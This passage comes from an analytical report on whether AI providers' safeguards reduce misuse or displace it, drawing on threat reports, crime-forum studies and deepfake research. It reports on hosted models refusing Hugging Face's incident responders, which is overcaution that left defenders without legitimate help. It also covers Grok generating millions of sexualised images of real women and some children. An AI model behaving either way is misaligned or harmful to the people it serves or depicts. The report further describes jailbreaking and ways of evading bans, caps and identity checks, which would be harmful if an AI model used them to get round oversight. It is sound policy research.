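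Since early 2025, OpenAI has also reported operators using models from more than one company. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes operators, apparently in China, who used or tried to use models from OpenAI and another American lab in connection with surveillance and with anti-American articles. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) reports that the company was finding this increasingly often. One example was an influence operation, probably Russian, that had returned after an earlier ban and used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video models.

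The Russian operation's return is evidence that banning it did not end the misuse, but its use of video models may only mean that it wanted videos. An abuser who already has several accounts at several companies has spent most of the $200 set-up cost from the theory section before anyone imposes a limit. The American agencies describe Chinese labs whose systems automatically switch to another route when a provider blocks one. For such users, a stricter limit at one company probably does little more than move requests elsewhere.

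### Other people's keys

An API key is a long password that lets a program use a customer's account. Programmers sometimes leave keys exposed by mistake in public code or mobile apps, and thieves collect them. When someone uses a stolen key, the provider bills the victim and records the activity under the victim's account. Identity checks do not help much, because the real customer has already passed them.

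Anthropic's September report contains several such cases:

- A French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks in the spring of 2026, and ran the campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. Of 42 targets, the hacktivist got inside at least 14.
- People whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.
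- A Russian-speaking criminal stole the keys of an AI vendor and switched to them at once. In a follow-up campaign this person attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Every attempt to reach that model failed.

All the keys came from customers, and Anthropic says nobody broke into its own systems.

Spending caps limit the damage from stolen keys. Resellers use a stolen key until its allowance runs out and then replace it, so a lower allowance means they need to steal more often. A thief who takes the key of a small customer with a $500 monthly cap can spend at most $500 before the next month. But thieves probably prefer the keys of large companies, which have high limits and enough traffic to hide the misuse.

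Stricter checks on new accounts could make stolen API keys more attractive. That would make the misuse more harmful, because an ordinary business would pay the bill and might come under suspicion. None of the cases shows this happening, since the hackers were already breaking into companies and took the keys along with other things. Researchers could test for it by checking whether reports of stolen keys rise in the months after a provider tightens its sign-up checks, but no provider publishes those figures over time.

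### Linking accounts, sharing tips and checking identity

A provider that can tell which accounts belong together can apply its limit to the whole group. If it linked all 273 of Zhipu's accounts and gave them one allowance of 2,000 requests a week, the group would use it up in about 11 minutes at three requests a second, or about 37 minutes at the slower average pace in the table. Zhipu would then need accounts that the provider could not link to the first ones, and getting those costs more than buying another phone code.

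The signs that link accounts are often ordinary. Anthropic noticed that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times. It also looks for thousands of variations on one request coming from hundreds of accounts, each of which would look harmless alone. It now tries to trace a suspicious network to an organisation before acting, so that it can ban all the accounts at once. Alibaba's second pool shows that it can still miss part of a network. These bans may also cut off students and hobbyists, because resellers mix their requests with those of distillers, though all of these customers are breaking Anthropic's rules on where it offers Claude.

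Sharing tips between companies addresses a weakness of the Lojack comparison in the theory section, which is that abusers move to the provider that detects least. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they founded with Microsoft, and the three American agencies recommend more such sharing. In the clearest published success, a small one, OpenAI told Anthropic about someone in Kenya who had returned to ChatGPT after a ban, and Anthropic then found and removed an account that was producing political tweets in batches of 50. The tweets had reached no real audience.

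In the biology platform case, by contrast, warnings to other labs and governments kept the operator out for a few days at most. No company has published how many bans began with another company's tip, or how long banned users stayed away.

The market for transfer stations suggests that identity checks raise the price of each new account. Anthropic bans accounts that fail these checks. It has also tightened verification for educational, security-research and start-up accounts, which fraudsters had exploited most. It has not said how many users it checked, how many failed or how many returned under another name. The checks are not a guarantee, since the criminal who targeted the thirty AI companies also ran an operation that got accounts through identity checks at other kinds of business.

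The strongest result any company has reported comes from a different approach, which reduces what a distiller can learn from each exchange. Anthropic restricted access to Claude's step-by-step reasoning, which holds much of the value for distillers. Early evidence in Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) suggests that this cut harvested data by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports the same result as a 10- to 100-fold reduction in extracted reasoning. Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts and reported wrongly flagging fewer than 0.1% of legitimate cases, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* (杨, 2026).

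This is a much larger effect than anyone has shown for a cap, and distillers can't avoid the restriction by opening new accounts, because it applies to every account. But the figure covers only what distillers took from Claude. Suppose they had been collecting 100 units of data from Claude and 100 from its rivals, and then collected 5 from Claude and 150 from the rivals. Anthropic would correctly report a 95% fall, but the total would have fallen by 22.5%. Zhipu's switch to another lab's model shows that this kind of shift can happen. To show how much moved, the other American labs would have to publish their own counts from before and after October.

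### When the blocked user is a defender

Refusals also push legitimate work to other models. Hosted models refused to help Hugging Face's response team analyse the July 2026 break-in, so the team used the open-weight model GLM 5.2 instead.

The defenders whom hosted models turned away got help from GLM, a family of models made by Zhipu, a company that Anthropic accuses of training on Claude's answers without permission. Safeguards and threat reports would not normally record this kind of move, since a refused request from a defender looks much like one from an attacker. In this case the attackers had already got in, so the refusals slowed only the people cleaning up.

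A low error rate can still affect many people. If a service handles ten million honest requests a day and wrongly blocks 0.1% of them, it blocks 10,000 honest requests a day. Most of those users can rephrase the request or try another service, but an incident response team has less time to do that, and its material will still look dangerous however it words the request.

Anthropic had the same difficulty in biology, where two researchers were using Claude to study and redesign toxins that could become either painkillers or weapons. It concluded that a filter cannot reliably tell what such users intend, and that only users it has vetted should have access to the most capable biology features. Vetting security teams in the same way would remove much of the friction on defenders while keeping it for everyone else. This would have helped Hugging Face only if its team had enrolled before the break-in,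 and the small organisations that most need outside help are probably the least likely to enrol in advance.

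## What offenders say and do: crime forums and sexual deepfakes

Blocked users drop out of a company's records, but some of them complain in public about what blocked them. Crime forums, where people trade hacking tools, stolen accounts and money-making schemes, hold years of such complaints. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched these forums for discussions of AI.

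Their source was CrimeBB, a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million forum posts and chat messages from over 15 years. They searched it for words such as "GPT" and "Claude" and kept 97,895 threads started between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 10 December 2025. A topic model, a program that groups texts by similarity of meaning, divided the threads into 122 topics. Eleven concerned AI, and none of those drew more than 100 new threads in a month. The true numbers were higher, because the program left many threads unsorted. On six forum boards devoted to AI, it failed to place 43.7% of the threads.

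Two of the researchers then read 3,202 threads and noted the themes. They had drawn about 600 at random, and a small language model had picked the rest as being about AI-assisted programming. The model's picks were long, detailed discussions of coding, and they would have misled the researchers on their own because they left out much more common uses that appeared in the random threads. Most people who made money with AI on these forums used it to produce spam blogs, e-books and fake social-media accounts.

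Anyone can join these forums, so they reveal little about states, organised gangs and invitation-only groups. Forum posts also leave out people who only read, and anyone who has moved to Telegram or Discord. Someone with a profitable method has good reason to keep it secret. Hughes and colleagues respond that successful methods have usually gone on sale on the forums before long, as guides or services, and that they found almost no such market for AI hacking tools. People who gave up after a refusal probably didn't post much about it, so the forums may make offenders look more persistent than they are.

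### "Dark AI" and broken workarounds

From 2023, sellers advertised "dark AI", chatbots that supposedly had no safeguards and were trained on criminal material. WormGPT was the best known. Forum users constantly asked for free access to these products, but hardly any described doing anything useful with one. The developers of one product withdrew it and admitted it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". They had built it on GPT-J 6B, an old model that anyone can download. Hughes and colleagues also cite a 2023 study of 212 such services, which all ran on just eight underlying systems.

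Dark AI was a ready-made substitute for chatbots with safeguards, but it failed because it worked poorly. Interest declined from early 2024, and most users went back to jailbreaking mainstream models, which means tricking them into ignoring their safeguards. Jailbreaking worked well at first, but complaints multiplied after late 2024 because working methods had become hard to find and usually lasted a few days or a week.

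Many users said DeepSeek, a Chinese model, had lighter safeguards than American models. Others ran open-weight models on their own computers, where a jailbreak keeps working because nobody updates the model. But they found that these models were far worse, ran slowly and needed powerful hardware. Hughes and colleagues concluded that safeguards were adding real friction for beginners, which they thought might seem surprising in a paper so critical of the AI industry.

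The complaints are good evidence that safeguards got in people's way, but weaker evidence that they prevented crime, because beginners had other reasons not to use AI. Ready-made attack scripts already circulate on the forums, often free, and beginners found them more useful than a chatbot. Even products without safeguards did not help much, because beginners could not spot mistakes in the generated code. Some of the low use in these years would probably have happened without safeguards.

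### Who gave up, who moved and who bought accounts

On the same forums, some people stopped, some moved elsewhere and some got around the restrictions, with little overlap between the three groups.

| Group | What got in the way | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners who wanted hacking help | Refusals, and code they could not fix | Gave up on AI, or used ready-made scripts |
| Persistent users | Refusals | Hunted for new jailbreaks, or moved to DeepSeek or an offline model |
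| Heavy users | Usage limits | Looked for cheap premium accounts |
| Skilled programmers | Very little | Asked ordinary coding questions that no safeguard would stop |
| Operators of fake accounts | Checks on devices and addresses | Rented residential proxies or ran farms of mobile phones |

Refusals depend on what the user asks for, while usage limits depend on how much they ask for. Buying a second account gets round the usage limit but not refusals, and a jailbreak gets round a refusal but still uses up the allowance. Only an open-weight model removes both obstacles, but its output is worse and the user needs equipment to run it.

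The study's encouraging conclusion concerns refusals, not usage limits. Hughes and colleagues report that many users reached their usage limits very quickly and went looking for cheap premium accounts, which an active resale trade supplied. They do not report that anyone committed less crime as a result. Many of the people who hit the limits were probably doing nothing criminal, since most of the success stories about AI coding came from users' day jobs and hobbies. Cost may discourage some people from leaving agents to run, since one user said that an AI left to improve a program unsupervised would use up a day's worth of paid credits, but that user also didn't trust the results.

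### Whether the finding still holds

Hughes and colleagues later extended their data to 10 July 2026 and read another 575 threads. From January, forum users had widely adopted Claude for programming, much as ordinary companies had. Novices still complained that they could not get it to produce working software. Jailbreaks had become more elaborate, which the researchers took as a sign that the companies' countermeasures were fairly successful. More scammers were selling fake Claude access, which made it riskier to buy a way around usage limits.

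Users who discussed agents mostly wanted them for dull administrative work and for running fake accounts. Hughes and colleagues found no sign that agents were disrupting the hacking side of cybercrime. They expect new criminal markets to form once ordinary businesses have agents working reliably, so this finding could soon be out of date. The intrusions in Anthropic's September report are newer evidence, and the people behind them, such as the suspected members of ShinyHunters, would be hard to find on an open forum.

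The complaint that offline models are much worse is probably the most outdated, because the UK AI Security Institute estimated in July that open-weight models trail by four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks. If the same lag applies to programming, open-weight models as good as the Claude models that spread through the forums in January arrived around the middle of the year, when the data ended.

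The leading open-weight models are generally too big for a home computer, so someone who wants privacy has to rent a server or settle for a smaller model. Smaller models are also getting easier to use. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) cites Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, released in February 2026 with official instructions and compressed versions for running on a user's own machine. Even so, Hughes and colleagues describe no rush to offline models in the first half of 2026. Jailbreaking mainstream models was still a major concern, which suggests that many users preferred to struggle with a hosted model than run their own.

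### Sexual deepfakes, where the substitute is ready

A sexual deepfake is a fake sexual image or video of a real person, usually a woman, who has not agreed to it. Offenders have had good open tools for years. In August 2022 Stability AI published the image generator Stable Diffusion with open weights, and users could switch off its filter against explicit images. Within months other people had built software that could generate images of a particular person from a few photographs.

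Offenders do not need to run any of this themselves, because "nudification" websites run such models for them through a simple page where they upload a photo. In September 2023, 34 of these services drew more than 24 million visitors, according to the research company Graphika. Hughes and colleagues quote a forum seller who charged $1 a picture in 2023, or $75 for 90. They suggest tracking such prices over time to see whether safeguards are making the images harder to produce.

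Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, reject the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument that a company might achieve nothing by refusing such requests when tools like these are easily available. They argue that a few companies' choices still affect the total amount of abuse, partly because a few models dominate. On three Reddit communities for explicit AI content, Alibaba's Wan 2.x accounted for 40% of the search results for ten open video models, compared with 16% on three ordinary AI communities.

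Kamachee and colleagues base their main argument on the offenders, many of whom are unskilled and some of whom are teenagers. Someone who would upload a classmate's photo to an app may not be willing to install software and train a model. The researchers compare this with piracy. Determined people can still find pirated films, but one study the researchers cite found that removing links from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%.

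Stability AI trained the 1.x versions of Stable Diffusion on weakly filtered web data, removed explicit images from the data for version 2, and appears to have let them back in for the next model, SDXL. Kamachee and colleagues compared these versions by counting the adapted models that users had shared on Civitai, the largest site for sharing such models. The last column below is calculated from their counts and ratios.

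| Version | Adapted models tagged explicit | Explicit models for each ordinary one | Ordinary models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x | 37,075 | 0.49 | About 75,700 |
| 2.x (filtered data) | 186 | 0.20 | About 930 |
| SDXL | 19,015 | 0.69 | About 27,600 |

The number of explicit models fell by 99.5% between versions 1.x and 2.x, but the number of ordinary models also fell, by 98.8%. Almost nobody adapted version 2 for any purpose, and the filtering may be only part of the reason. The ratio of explicit to ordinary models, which accounts for this general decline, fell by about 60%. This suggests that filtering makes a model less attractive to people who want explicit images. It does not show that fewer people made such images, because users could stay with version 1 and later move to SDXL. "Explicit" also covers images of invented people and consenting adults.

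Civitai's ban on models designed to imitate real people is a clearer case of misuse moving elsewhere. The site introduced the ban in May 2025, under pressure from payment companies and new laws. Deepfake makers then worked together to re-upload more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. Some stayed there for nearly five months despite requests to remove them. The organisers were the committed minority, so we can't infer from their success what casual users did when they found the old page gone.

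### Grok before and after the paywall

In the winter of 2025–26 the AI company xAI did the opposite and removed friction. Its chatbot Grok has an account on the social network X, and anyone could reply to a woman's photo and ask Grok to put her in a bikini. Grok then posted the result publicly. On 31 December Elon Musk, who owns both services, shared a picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), found that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before this and more than 4.4 million in the next nine.

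They estimated that at least 41% of the images, or 1.8 million, sexualised women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 that about three million images were sexualised, including about 23,000 of children.

Nudification sites had already been running for years, so this surge can't be explained by people moving to Grok from harder-to-use tools. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) measured a board on the forum 4chan where people ask strangers to make sexual deepfakes for them. Over 41 days, its users posted images or videos about 2,000 times a day, while Grok averaged about 490,000 a day in those nine days. Most of Grok's images were milder than what the specialist tools produce, and Musk's post had turned making them into a craze. Still, many people who had apparently not gone to the trouble before did this when it took one sentence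 and no money.

Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that X had introduced Grok's image tools for free, with daily limits. The limits did not prevent the surge in sexualized images, since a cap per user does little when many users each want a few pictures.

On 8 or 9 January X restricted image generation to paying subscribers, which victims and politicians called "insulting" and "not effective" (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*). On 14 January X announced a block on edits that put real people into revealing clothing, which applied to paying users too (Bloomberg, 2026, *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People*).

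AI Forensics, a European campaign group, published the best measurements from before and after the paywall in *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026). It found that verified users, who get that status by subscribing, made 22% of the images before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards. People in minimal clothing appeared in about half of the images at the turn of the year, but in fewer than 10% by 13–14 January.

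These figures let us roughly separate the effects of the two measures. Suppose Grok had been making 100 images a day on X, 50 of them showing people in minimal clothing. If the paywall removed everyone except the verified users, and they carried on as before, 22 images would remain, 11 of them showing people in minimal clothing. At the lower share of 10%, those 11 would fall to about two. On these assumptions, the paywall accounts for most of the drop and a change in what Grok would draw accounts for the rest. But some people presumably subscribed to continue, and the craze may have been fading anyway. Conger and colleagues say the paywall significantly reduced the number of images but give no figure. AI Forensics made its second measurement around the time of X's announcement, so X had probably begun blocking some requests earlier.

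The nearest substitute was the same company's Grok website and app, which stayed free. The website did not even require a login. AI Forensics examined about 2,000 conversations with Grok there and found that the overwhelming majority involved nudity or sexual activity, much of it more graphic than anything on X. Nobody seems to have counted how many users moved from X to the website. If many did, the images became more graphic but fewer people saw them. The smaller audience matters because the abuse on X was largely public humiliation. In AI Forensics' sample from X, 95% of requests to Grok were replies to somebody else's post.

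Charging also removes some anonymity. *Grok'd*, a quick analysis by the British non-profit Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), argues that paying users are easier to trace and to keep out after a ban because they have to supply billing details. X accepts cryptocurrency, which weakens this effect, but CIR thinks having to pay in cryptocurrency would still put off casual abusers. More than half of the 1,625 abusive requests in CIR's one-hour sample used similar or repeated wording, so a filter for common phrases could have caught many of them without affecting other users.

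### After a deepfake site closed

MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, shut down on 5 May 2025 after a company it depended on withdrew its service. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish such images. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, measured what happened on 4chan and two other sites that they did not name.

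They used a synthetic control, a method that estimates what would have happened without the change. For each site, they found a weighted mix of its other pornographic sections whose combined activity closely tracked that of the deepfake section before April 2025. They then compared the two over the following 23 weeks.

| Site and section | Extra posts a week | Extra newly active contributors a week |
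|---|---|---|
| Site A, deepfakes | 737 | 111 |
| Site B, AI-generated | 103 | 11 |
| 4chan, adult requests | 3,294 | Not known, as users are anonymous |

Two other sections of Site B, for fakes and for celebrities, showed no significant change. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts on 4chan, 86% asked for sexual deepfakes, mostly of private people such as girlfriends, colleagues and classmates.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that activity moved between sites instead of shrinking. Some of it surely did, but the increase looks too large for that to be the whole explanation. MrDeepfakes had accumulated 48,734 posts over its seven years, or about 134 a week. That is less than a fifth of the weekly increase on Site A alone, although MrDeepfakes may have been busier near the end. Activity on Site A also began to rise above the prediction in mid-March, before the House vote and the closure. Image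 and video generators were improving throughout 2025, which would have increased deepfakes but not ordinary pornography, and the synthetic control cannot account for that. The study is good evidence that closing MrDeepfakes and passing the law did not reverse the growth, but it doesn't show how much faster deepfakes would have grown otherwise.

*It Takes a Forum* (2026) tracked posts promoting nudification apps in six Reddit communities and found that mentions of the leading app dwindled after a change to terms of service in October 2025. The decline indicates less advertising but not necessarily less use, since customers who already knew the app could keep using it.

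### Whether partial safeguards matter

Two papers from 2026 doubt that safeguards and access restrictions achieve much once good open-weight models are available. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, go through the main kinds of safeguard and explain how each one fails:

- Developers can filter hacking material out of the training data, but a model that reasons well about software can work out an attack without having seen one.
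- Refusals wear off when somebody retrains the model on a small set of examples.
- Filters on the model's answers miss an attack that consists of many harmless-looking steps.
- Access controls stop mattering once someone publishes, steals or copies a comparable model, and the developer cannot update a copy that people have downloaded.

An attacker whose agents cost little to run can also tolerate failing on most targets. Zhuo and colleagues therefore want defenders to build their own attacking agents, under supervision, and learn from them.

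Zhuo and colleagues' technical points are hard to dispute, but they assume an attacker who is technically skilled and lacks only labour. Most people on the crime forums do not fit that description. They had access to open-weight models for three years and mostly made spam. Zhuo and colleagues also concede that safeguards may slow harmful use for a while. If open-weight models stay several months behind, each new closed model brings a new delay, which helps only if defenders can use the model in the meantime.

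Gomes worries more that misuse will go unseen. He argues that people who cannot get access legitimately will turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers and private copies of models, where nobody is monitoring them. He prefers to let open-weight models circulate and to build safeguards into the chips that run them, for example by logging training runs and capping the computing power available to unverified work. As evidence that restrictions push people elsewhere, he cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about seven months, and a 2025 survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that their staff were using banned AI tools.

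Both figures show that some people get round restrictions, but not how many obeyed them. An organisation of 10,000 people would count towards the 69% if a handful of them broke the rule. Gomes's point about visibility has better support, since Anthropic could not see the answers that the biology platform later got from other companies' models. The offline models on the crime forums have no operator who could notice misuse.

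Whether friction reduces misuse or moves it elsewhere depends on the kind of misuse. One skilled hacker with a good agent can attack thousands of organisations, so the total harm depends heavily on the few most capable people, who can run their own models. With sexual deepfakes, an offender often targets one person they know, so the total depends more on how many people try. The surge on Grok suggests that small differences in effort greatly change how many do, as Kamachee and colleagues would predict. Organised groups that produce deepfakes in bulk are more like the hackers, and the rescue of the Civitai models shows how quickly they adapt.

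The skill barrier is also weaker than it looks for individuals, because nudification sites and 4chan volunteers supply the skill. A teenager refused by one chatbot needs only a web search and perhaps a dollar to get the image elsewhere. To find out how many do this, researchers could count visits to nudification sites, as Graphika did in 2023, and compare the weeks before and after X's restrictions of January 2026. Nobody seems to have published that comparison.
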